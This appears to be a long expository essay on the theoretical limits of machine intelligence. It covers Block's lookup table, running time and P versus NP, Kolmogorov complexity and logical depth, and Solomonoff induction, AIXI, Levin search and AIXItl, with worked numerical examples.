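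Block's table is a small control with the right contents in memory. If only behaviour counts and memory is unlimited, the table is enough to make the existence claim true, at least for conversations of bounded length. Aaronson (2011) makes a similar argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He allows 10²⁰ bits for the longest exchange anyone would need before judging whether the other party has a mind. A Turing machine could consult a table of all such exchanges because the table is finite, so no theorem about what is computable can show that machines must fail the imitation game. Anyone who thinks they must fail has to argue that success would require too much time or memory, or too large a program.

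The table is certainly too large to store. Choi considers conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, of these, and the table needs an entry for each. A 100-word reply takes roughly 1,300 bits, so the table needs about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Yet any one of these conversations would fit into 170 bytes. A machine that computes its replies needs room for its program, its calculations and the current conversation, but not for every other possible conversation.

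The computer scientist Stuart Shieber derived a limit from physics alone by calculating how much information space and time can hold and transmit. In *…“blockhead” argument…*, a blog post about his paper, he concludes that a memorizing machine could pass a test of a few seconds at most, which he does not count as a Turing test. If he is right, an interrogator can rule out a complete table after several minutes of good conversation.

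Block would probably reply that the size of our universe is irrelevant because his point concerns the concept of intelligence. A larger universe could have room for the table, and if the table would not be intelligent there, then intelligence requires more than producing the right replies. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour. It doesn't affect Shieber's argument about evidence, because an interrogator in this universe needs to know only what could be producing the replies here.

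For the same reason, a machine that passes a long test must have a program far shorter than a list of its possible answers. Aaronson says some philosophers have used this against John Searle's argument that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. They grant that a giant table would not understand its replies, but they say that to explain how a compact, fast program could do equally well, we would have to suppose that it represents concepts, reasons and learns. Aaronson finds this interesting but hesitates to endorse it, because it would mean that two systems with identical answers differ in whether they have minds just because one is exponentially larger.

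Choi is more willing to say which systems know addition. A circuit that adds two n-digit numbers never makes a mistake, but in his view it does not know addition, because longer numbers require a larger circuit, whereas a fixed written procedure does, like the man with the scratchpad. The comparison depends on Choi's choice to leave working memory out of the length of the description, because on a computer with fixed memory the procedure also fails on numbers that are too long. The remaining difference is that, to add longer numbers, the circuit needs more parts, while the procedure needs only more memory and no change to its rules. This supports the idea of a small control with a large memory, but only for abilities whose procedure the machine already has.

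### Why running time matters to philosophy

Aaronson argues that even when a problem is known to be computable, the number of steps it takes should matter to philosophers as well as engineers, because some differences in quantity are so large that they amount to differences in kind. His example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

Complexity theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n², and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The division is crude, since 1.00000001ⁿ steps is far fewer than n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for any practical input size. But Aaronson reports that the division has matched what is practical so often that researchers are comfortable with it.

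The difference between polynomial and exponential running time is especially important for the hardware claim. If an algorithm takes n² steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs about 32 times as long in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer can handle inputs only about ten units longer, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Adding processors doesn't help much either, unless their number grows exponentially with the length of the input.

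Aaronson's historical example is a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. No machine can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but a machine can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. For n = 1,000, even an alphabet of two symbols gives more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Gödel saw that a method taking only about n or n² steps would let machines do the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. In modern terms, he was asking whether P equals NP, that is, whether a machine can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists assume the answer is no.

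The difficulty of such problems is still uncertain. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can always solve 3-SAT in about 2^(cn) steps. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a computer check confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Williams and the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo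 and Ramamohan Paturi, are helping to organise an independent review.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) treats both announcements as claims. It says that if they hold, many related problems would also have faster algorithms, though it is unclear whether these include problems whose solution must form a connected network. Williams told AFP that the result is still theoretical. But if it survives review, a better program will have achieved a kind of improvement that no faster processor could.

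None of this shows that people can do what machines can't. Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people solve the hardest problems in NP efficiently, and factoring large numbers is hard for people too. But he thinks people may be better at some special cases. For example, anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one in each, but the standard programs of 2011, given this problem as a logical formula, would take an exponential number of steps trying different arrangements. This would be an objection to machine intelligence only if no efficient program could notice such patterns, and nobody has shown that.

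Aaronson also reports a suggestion by the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program for the imitation game might exist but take exponential resources to find. The existence claim would then be true, yet people might never be able to write the program. Evolution did find something that works, the human brain, but Aaronson says nobody is close to being able to calculate from complexity theory whether four billion years is a long or a short time for that search.

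Cognitive scientists face the same constraint when they explain an ability as a computation, because the explanation fails if the brain could not finish the computation in time. To check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, for example, one could try every combination of true and false. Five independent beliefs give 32 combinations, but 100 give more than 10³⁰. Herbert Simon and others concluded that human rationality must be bounded, and that people rely on rules of thumb that work in some circumstances and fail in others. Iris van Rooij proposed a more precise condition in 2008. A theory of a mental ability may include a problem that is intractable in general if the problem becomes tractable when certain features of the input stay as small as they are in real life.

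Results about intractability usually concern the worst case, which limits what we can infer from them about minds. Planning the best moves in Tetris, or approximately the best, is intractable even if the player knows all the coming pieces. But the proof uses sequences of pieces designed to be hard, so we can learn little from it about the sequences players usually get.

By Wang's definition, an intelligent system has to work with insufficient knowledge and resources, and respond to new tasks whose timing it doesn't control. By contrast, an ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds usually gives no answer after two and no better answer after seven. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, reject any requirement that resources be scarce. They argue that vastly more computing power would not make a computer less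 intelligent, and that a smaller brain would not make a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human.

Their examples are convincing about how people use the word. Wang makes a better point about design in *A General Theory of Intelligence*: systems with limited resources work in fundamentally different ways from systems with unlimited resources, and adding resources to the first kind does not necessarily turn it into the second. A chess player with unlimited time could examine every line of play to the end, so it would never need to learn which moves to ignore.

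## What Kolmogorov complexity says about a small control

Blank memory gives a machine room for information, but the information still has to come from somewhere. To work out how much a small control can supply, we need a measure of the information in a string of symbols. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov introduced one in 1964. In their survey of the subject, Zvonkin and Levin describe it as the smallest number of binary digits from which someone could recover the object completely. In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

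K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where U is a fixed universal machine, p is a program that makes U print x and halt, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The program has to be *self-delimiting*, which means that U can tell where it ends without a separate end marker.

A very short program can print the million-digit binary string 010101… by repeating "01" half a million times. But if a string records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain why with a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of n digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be printed by a program more than c bits shorter than the string. For example, fewer than one string in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter.

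The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. If x is the coin-toss record with every digit flipped and y is the original record, K(x) is about a million bits but K(x|y) is tiny, because the program only has to flip the digits back. If y is 010101…, it doesn't help, and K(x|y) is still about a million bits. K(x|y) can also fall between these extremes. Choi points out that someone who wants the product of two numbers but knows only one of them lacks an amount of information proportional to the size of the other, which is about 3,300 bits for two random thousand-digit numbers. Someone who knows both factors needs only a procedure for multiplying.

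### The choice of machine

K(x) depends on which universal machine U runs the programs. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant C, the same for every string x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C

The physicist Charles Bennett explains why in *Complexity in the Universe*. A program for one machine will run on another if it starts with a fixed prefix that makes the second machine simulate the first. If the longer of the two prefixes takes 1,000 bits, a string's complexities on the two machines never differ by more than 1,000 bits. For a million coin tosses, that is at most 0.1 per cent.

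Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, warn that C, the constant that bounds how much a string's complexity can differ between two universal machines, can be arbitrarily large, so the choice of machine can determine the result for short strings. To address this, they run a huge sample of small Turing machines on blank tapes and count how often each string appears, treating common strings as simple. If a string is equally likely beforehand to come from chance or from a rule, the probability on this measure that it came from chance is 0.58 for HHHHHTTTTT and 0.83 for HTTHTHHHTT.

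The claim that intelligence needs only a short program has the same problem. Suppose someone had the 10⁹-digit program that Turing wanted for the imitation game. An engineer could build it into a new universal machine that runs it whenever the input starts with 1 and behaves like an ordinary universal machine when the input starts with 0. On this machine, the program for intelligence is one bit long. The invariance theorem still holds, but the constant between this machine and an ordinary one may be close to a billion bits. Counting the control's rule table as well solves the problem, because the new machine's table would take about a billion bits, compared with 163 for Minsky's.

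Michael Timothy Bennett goes further in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024). He argues that any connection between simplicity and the ability to generalize depends on the interpreter, because simplicity is a property of a description's form and generalization is a property of its function. His proof uses a language with a separate word for every possible behaviour, so every behaviour has a one-word description and none is simpler than another. This is the extreme case of the rigged machine. Bennett accepts that real systems have a finite vocabulary, and that simple forms can then go together with good generalization. His objection is a good one against anyone who calls a program short without naming the machine that runs it. It is much weaker when the question is how complexity changes as a given machine gets more memory, because the constant stays the same.

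### Why no program can compute K

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have a billion bits or fewer. But the second program consists of the first program, a short loop and the number one billion, which takes 30 binary digits. Unless the first program is enormous, the second is far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the fact that any program printing that string must be longer than a billion bits. If the first program is enormous, replacing one billion with a large enough number gives the same contradiction.

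Trying every shorter program does not work either, because some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which. We can find only an upper bound, since K(x) is no greater than the length of any program that prints x. File compression gives such bounds, though they are often poor. Gauvrit and colleagues note that compression programs look for statistical regularities, and so fail to detect that a short program generates the digits of π.

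### How much blank memory adds

Now take a deterministic machine with control c and n blank memory cells, and let it run for t steps without any input. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give a general bound for systems that follow a computable rule from a known start. For this machine it becomes

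K(configuration after t steps) ≤ K(c) + K(n) + K(t) + O(1)

The proof constructs a program that prints the configuration. The program contains the shortest descriptions of c, n and t, one after another, and a general simulator of Turing machines. The descriptions have to be self-delimiting so that the program can tell where each one ends. The simulator sets up n blank cells, applies the rules of c exactly t times, and prints the configuration. The O(1) term is the length of the simulator, which is the same for every c, n and t.

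When a rule F is applied repeatedly, Choi's version for a single step bounds the conditional complexity of the next output, given the current one, by the length of F plus a constant. Each later step uses the same F, so t steps don't add t times as much information as one step. A description needs to include F only once, together with the number of times to apply it.

Suppose the machine has 10¹⁵ cells and runs for 10¹⁸ steps. With Minsky's four symbols, the cells can hold 250 terabytes, and at a billion steps a second the run takes about 32 years. In binary, the number of cells has 50 digits and the number of steps has 60. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use a simple code to mark where such a number ends. They put the number's length in front of it, and in front of that a row of 1s and a 0 to show how many digits the length has. This adds 13 bits to each of the two numbers.

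| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Minsky's rule table | 163 |
| Number of memory cells | 50 |
| Number of steps | 60 |
| Marks that show where the two numbers end | 26 |
| Total, without the constant | 299 |

This is enough for any numbers up to that size. The round numbers 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ take even less, because "ten to the fifteenth" is a short description. Doubling the memory adds about one bit to the bound, and making both the memory and the running time a thousand times larger adds about 20. A control with a megabyte of rules would raise the total to about eight million bits, still a tiny fraction of what the memory can hold.

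If the machine halts by itself, even the 60 bits for the running time are unnecessary, because the simulator can find the halting time by running the machine with the given control and memory size. The term K(t) matters only when somebody outside the machine chooses when to look. A control that counts upwards in binary will eventually write every string, including the text of every book, but anyone who wants a particular book has to supply the number of steps at which it appears, and that number contains as much information as the book. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) describes a similar result in physics. If a system starts in a simple state and repeats a simple rule, describing its state at time t amounts to describing t. Wojciech Zurek derived from this that the system's entropy grows only with the logarithm of time, until it has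 run long enough to return to earlier states.

A passage in memory can be more complex than the whole memory, because a description of the passage must also give its location. In the example above, two addresses with their end marks take another 126 bits, so no passage in the 10¹⁵ cells has a complexity above 425 bits plus the constant. If the constant is 4,000 bits, which is a generous allowance, every passage has a complexity below 5,000 bits. If someone in the next room then tosses a coin 10,000 times, the probability that the record of the tosses has a complexity of 5,000 bits or less is at most 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. The machine's memory will almost certainly not contain that record, however long the machine has been calculating.

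Much of what people know about their world resembles the coin tosses in this respect. Logic and arithmetic don't determine the names of the streets in a town, or which sound means "dog" in English. Charles Bennett's biological example is the "frozen accidents" in a genome, which are evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone the other way. He estimates that distant parts of a higher organism share a hundred million bits of information or more. A small control with blank memory cannot work out such facts, so they have to be in its program or reach it as input. Input raises the bound by its own complexity, K(input). Tossing coins inside the machine would raise the bound too, but the extra bits would describe only the coins.

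### Low complexity and high ability

Some people have used this limit to argue against self-improving machines. They say that a closed system cannot make itself more intelligent because it cannot raise its own complexity, so it needs a rich supply of sensory data to grow. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, accepts the mathematics but denies that complexity has much to do with ability. Random noise has the highest complexity, so a machine could raise its own without limit by "swallowing a bucket of random bits" and not get better at anything.

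Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates an artificial biology, lets 10⁴⁴ organisms compete over many generations, and prints the winner. The winner might be extremely intricate, yet its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program. A few million random changes to the winner would raise its complexity sharply, but there is no reason to expect them to improve it. Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that unfolds into an entire universe, with a civilization that spends an immense time doing science and mathematics. Everything this civilization learned would have a complexity of 400 bits. The person who wrote the program would have a much higher complexity, because it takes many bits to single out one particular brain, but would be far less capable than the civilization.

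A more technical version of the argument against self-improvement rests on the theorem that no program can solve the halting problem for all machines up to a given size unless its own complexity is at least about that size. This seems to imply that a more complex machine can solve more cases. Yudkowsky calls this inference a non sequitur, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on what a machine of some complexity can do. He would be astonished if any 500-state machine solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. He concedes that the limit is real, and that a closed system could never settle certain questions about fairly small machines.

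His treatment of the senses closely fits the bound on blank memory. A closed machine with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have within some number of steps, along with its own reaction to each, without any increase in complexity. So, in his view, the senses can give it hardly any mathematics it could not have found without them. It could, however, learn where in the universe it is by looking at the real stars. A machine could list every possible street map, but the list would not show which map is correct for the town it is in.

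Nobody has shown that a 400-bit program for a civilization exists. Yudkowsky's example shows only that low complexity does not rule out great ability. Finzi and colleagues discuss a real case, AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, yet the trained network is large and plays better than any person. If its random choices come from a short pseudorandom generator, a short program can reproduce the whole training run, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But the rules of a board game specify its world completely, so AlphaZero did not have to learn outside facts such as street names.

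Finzi and colleagues think that Kolmogorov complexity misses what AlphaZero gained because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The trained network is nothing new to such an observer, since it follows from the rules. They make the same point with the Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. An unlimited observer can calculate any later state exactly, but an observer with limited time does better to learn the objects that emerge on the grid and how they move, which is knowledge that isn't in the rule. Their measure, *epiplexity*, is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. A simple way to estimate it is to train a network on the data and add up, over the course of training, how far its error exceeds its final level. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, epiplexity can grow substantially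 through computation alone.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett had earlier proposed measuring the work a short program does by its running time instead of its length. He calls this measure *logical depth*. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts his first tentative definition, the time the shortest program for a string takes to run. This definition was unstable because the shortest program might take centuries, while another only a few bits longer printed the same string at once from a stored copy. A tiny change in the string or the machine could then make the fast program the shortest one, and the depth would fall sharply.

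In a later post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Each of those s bits is an unexplained assumption in the fast program, so a large s is strong evidence that the object has a long history of computation. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013), Antunes, Souto and Vitányi prove that changing s by a single bit can change the depth by an amount that, over a suitable sequence of strings, grows faster than any computable function.

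| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million 0s | low | low: a short loop prints them quickly |
| A million coin tosses | high | low: a program copies them out |
| The second million digits of π | low | possibly high: no short, fast program is known |

Nobody has proved that the digits of π are deep, and no general method can prove that an object is shallow. But Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He calls this the slow growth law. A small control can therefore build up depth in its blank memory if it runs for long enough. In Bennett's illustration, pseudorandom choices replace every chance event in the history of the Earth. The plants and animals of this substitute world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but they would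 be about as deep as the real ones.

Copying hardly changes depth, so a machine can acquire a deep object quickly if one already exists. A flask of sterile nutrient would take an enormous time to produce bacteria, but a single bacterium can quickly fill it with descendants. Human writing can similarly spare a machine long work by giving it the results, such as proofs and well-tested methods. It also contains facts that no calculation would reveal.

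Depth is not a measure of ability either. The digits of π may be very deep, but they cannot solve problems. Bennett's idea of a *wise* object is closer to ability. A wise object is deep and also makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute. One example is a complete list of which programs halt. The number Omega, the probability that a universal machine will halt if coin tosses supply its program, contains the same answers in exponentially less space. But extracting them takes so long that Bennett counts Omega as shallow, and its digits are as random as coin tosses. A memory could hold the answers to many questions in this form and still be useless to anyone who had to answer them in a limited time.

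### Consequences for the existence and learning claims

The theory of Kolmogorov complexity does not give the length of the shortest program that would make an ordinary small control behave intelligently. The length of a working program would be an upper bound, but no general method could determine how much shorter another might be. A lower bound depends on what the machine has to know. To play Turing's imitation game in English, it needs the vocabulary and a good deal of general knowledge before the conversation starts, and no short rule is likely to generate the many accidents of history these contain. A machine that only has to be able to learn English could start with far less.

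For the learning claim, the bound sets a minimum amount of experience. If a small control starts with an empty memory, nearly all the complexity of what the memory later holds must come from the input. Turing supposed that the imitation game would take 10⁹ binary digits. If those digits had no shorter description, a pupil that received one bit with each reward or punishment would need nearly a billion rewards and punishments, which would take about 32 years at one per second without a break. This supports Turing's view that rewards and punishments are not enough. The pupil would need far fewer if most of the digits followed from a short rule. In either case, a machine with access to a large library could get enough bits, though a simple learner might not be able to use them.

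None of these limits involves running time, which is a large omission. Either "print yes" or "print no" correctly answers whether White has a winning strategy in chess, so the answer has almost no Kolmogorov complexity, yet nobody knows which program is correct. A short program for intelligence could exist and still take longer than the age of the universe to produce its first sentence. Antunes and colleagues prove that the running times of shortest programs can grow faster than any computable function along a sequence of strings. Leonid Levin's time-bounded version of complexity takes running time into account by adding its logarithm to the program's length.

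## Short programs that can learn anything computable, and what they cost

The best formal support for the learning claim comes from two definitions. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method for predicting any sequence that a program can generate, without knowing the program in advance. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts. Each definition fits in one line of mathematics, but no machine can compute either. Versions that a machine can run take time that grows exponentially with the length of the programs they search.

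### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the digits seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. The weights come from coin tosses. If someone writes a program for a universal machine by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of writing a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves the chance. The probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output will begin with x:

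ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, except those that only add unused bits to a shorter one. According to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), the shortest program usually contributes most of the sum. After seeing x, the method assigns probability ξ(x1) / ξ(x) to the next bit being 1.

Suppose the digits so far are 0101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 followed by only 1s. The 10-bit program has 16 times the weight, so the method predicts a 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If the next digit is a 1 instead, the 10-bit program is ruled out and only the 14-bit program counts from then on. Infinitely many programs actually fit any finite string, but the same principle applies.

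If a program of K bits generates the whole sequence, the method makes at most K wrong guesses. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sum, so ξ never falls below 2^(−K), however many digits arrive. Each wrong guess at least halves ξ, because the method guesses the likelier digit and the other digit has a probability of one half or less. If the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the method therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

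Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the corresponding result for sequences that involve chance:

Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1)

Here μ is the process that generates the sequence, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At step t, the true probability of a 0 is μₜ and the method's estimate is ξₜ. E is the average over the sequences that μ can produce. The left side adds up infinitely many squared errors, and apart from a constant the total stays below about 0.35 × K(μ), so the errors must shrink towards zero.

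Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and a description of it takes 100 bits. Someone who knows the bias and always guesses heads can expect 300,000 mistakes in a million tosses. Under Hutter's bound, the expected number for Solomonoff's method is at most about 9,300 higher, which is less than one extra mistake per hundred tosses.

Such a learner would need little more experience than the minimum that Kolmogorov complexity sets, because it makes at most about one mistake for each bit of information it has to learn.

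No machine can calculate ξ exactly, though, because there is no general way to find out which programs will eventually print x. A machine could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it prints x. The total would approach ξ(x) from below, but nobody could tell how close it was. Any computable substitute will fail on some simple sequences, a limit that Shane Legg later made precise.

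### An agent that plans with every program

A predictor only watches, whereas Hutter's agent, AIXI, has to act. In each cycle t it takes an action aₜ and then receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, which is a number. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give this formula for its choice:

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) Σ_q 2^(−|q|)

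The last sum covers every program q for which

U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ

U is a universal machine, and q is a program, |q| bits long, that might describe the agent's surroundings. The agent looks m cycles ahead. Each Σ sums over the items in its subscript, max takes the largest value, and argmax takes the action that gives the largest value.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. A possible future is a series of actions with the observations and rewards that follow them. For each possible future, the formula adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the agent's whole past and then that future, and multiplies the sum by the total reward in that future. It then works backwards from the last cycle to the present, averaging over what the agent might observe and choosing the best action each time.

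Suppose AIXI considers only the current cycle's reward and has two buttons, and two programs fit its past. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the right button gives 3 and the left gives nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the left button's expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the right button's is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 5 in the 12-bit program, its expected reward would be 1.0, and AIXI would press right.

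Hutter offers AIXI partly as a definition of the problem of artificial intelligence. He observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not do the same for driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the driver has to solve. This counts against the hardware claim, since even a fast computer needs a specification of what to compute.

He also distinguishes the experience an agent needs from the computation it needs. Someone who has the public key for RSA, a common type of encryption, already has enough information to read the messages, because the key determines the secret factors. The decoding procedure has a very short description, so AIXI would have almost nothing to learn. Finding the factors takes a long time, but AIXI's definition doesn't count computing time.

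Hutter and Legg used the same weights to define intelligence as a number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale, because an IQ only compares a person with other people. They also wanted a measure that applies to animals and unfamiliar machines, which may not understand instructions. Researchers guide animals with rewards, so the measure uses rewards too. Legg and Hutter admit that such a test mixes up learning what the task is with being able to do it. The formula is

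Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

where π is a policy, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. The sum runs over every computable environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that the policy can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a million times less. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

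This measure cannot be computed either, and it doesn't rule out lookup tables. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version in which later rewards count for less. An agent could score almost as well as AIXI on this version by storing AIXI's responses for the first k cycles in a table, if k is large enough that later rewards hardly matter. Like Block's conversation machine, this agent would behave intelligently for a limited time without calculating anything, and nobody could calculate the entries for its table.

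### Levin search and the price of a bit

A machine can search through programs if it limits how long each one runs. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a *universal search* for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. Phase i runs every program p shorter than i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. If no program produces a correct answer, the next phase doubles the time for each and admits programs one bit longer.

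If some program p solves the problem, the search takes at most about

2^(|p|) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

steps. Levin's complexity measure Kt uses the same exchange rate between length and time:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) prints x within t steps }

For example, a 20-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps scores 60, while a 35-bit program for the same string that takes 2¹⁰ steps scores 45. Adding one bit to a program raises its score as much as doubling its running time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt therefore favours the longer program, and so does universal search. The search finds an answer x in roughly 2^Kt(x) steps, not counting the time spent checking candidates. Whether White can force a win in chess has a one-word answer with a tiny Kt, but the search can't find it because nobody knows a quick way to check it.

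Apart from a constant factor, universal search is as fast as any other method for such problems, including methods nobody has discovered. If the faster 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 passes review, universal search has matched its speed since 1973 whenever the conditions have a solution. This has had no practical use because the constant factor, 2^(|p|), is too large.

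Suppose the program needed is 100 bits long, which is about as much space as 12 letters of text. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, strings of that length. A computer that runs 10¹⁸ of them per second, each for a single step, would need about 40,000 years to try them all. The next table gives the times for other lengths and for a computer a thousand times faster.

| Length of program | 10¹⁸ trials a second | 10²¹ trials a second |
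|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1 second | 1 millisecond |
| 80 bits | 14 days | 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years | 40 years |
| 120 bits | 42 billion years | 42 million years |
| 163 bits, the length of Minsky's rule table | 4 × 10²³ years | 4 × 10²⁰ years |

In the same time, the faster machine can search programs only about 10 bits longer. The real times would be longer, because one step is hardly enough to test a program. If each trial takes a billion steps, the slower machine can search only 70-bit programs in 40,000 years.

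These figures apply to a blind search, and neither evolution nor human programmers try every string in order. Hutter reports that researchers have used Levin search successfully when they applied it with care. A designer can also shorten the search by giving the machine a language in which useful programs are short, but the designer then supplies part of the solution, as does someone who fills a universal machine's tape in advance.

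### A fastest algorithm for everything

Universal search can't help with problems whose answers take long to check. Hutter's 2002 algorithm avoids checking answers by searching for proofs that a program is correct. It starts from an exact specification of the problem, which may be a slow program that solves it, and does three things at the same time:

1. With 10 per cent of its time, it goes through all possible proofs. When it finds a proof that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit, it adds that program to a list.
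2. With another 10 per cent, it calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the input at hand.
3. With the remaining 80 per cent, it runs the program with the lowest limit found so far.

For any program p with a provable time limit t_p(x) on input x, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c

where d and c do not depend on x. To multiply two n × n matrices, the school method takes about n³ steps, and a known method takes about n^2.81. If a method that takes n² log n steps exists and someone could prove that it works, Hutter's algorithm already matches it to within a factor of about five on large enough matrices, although nobody has found that method.

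The matrices would have to be enormous, because c grows as 2^l, where l is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits (125 bytes), c exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. A computer running at 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) claims to combine Levin's and Hutter's methods into one that takes only about l² times t_p(x). However, a method that tries proofs in order of length must go through about 2^l of them before reaching one of length l, and his bound doesn't include those steps.

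Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a task is also among the shortest that provably do it, because his own algorithm is short and almost as fast as any longer one on large inputs. This result favours small controls. He also says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. That excludes much of what people want from general intelligence, unless they accept something like AIXI's formula as the specification.

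### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, applies the same idea to an agent. It competes with all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program has to produce an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn from then on. The agent works like this:

1. Write out every string up to a chosen proof length, and keep those that prove that some program never overestimates its reward.
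2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all remaining programs for t steps.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, read the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

Without the proofs, a useless program could win every time by printing an enormous estimate. Hutter calculates each program's expected reward using the same weights as AIXI, so the estimates are comparable.

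AIXItl itself has a short description, consisting of a fixed part plus the three limits, and its length grows only with the logarithms of those limits. Even if l is 10⁹ bits, t is 10¹⁸ steps and the proofs may have 10¹⁰ bits, the three numbers take only about 120 bits. But each action takes about t × 2^l steps. At l = 100 and t = 1, that is 40,000 years per action on the computer in the earlier example. With Turing's 10⁹ digits for l, the factor 2^l has about 300 million digits. The search for proofs, which the agent does once at the start, takes even longer.

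Hutter concludes that if any Turing machine can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, though it may be slower by a very large constant factor. Among his conditions, the program to be matched must have a short proof that its estimates are sound. Some programs may act well without a short proof, or without any proof. The program must also be able to take over in the middle of another program's plan, which can be as hard as continuing a stranger's game of chess.

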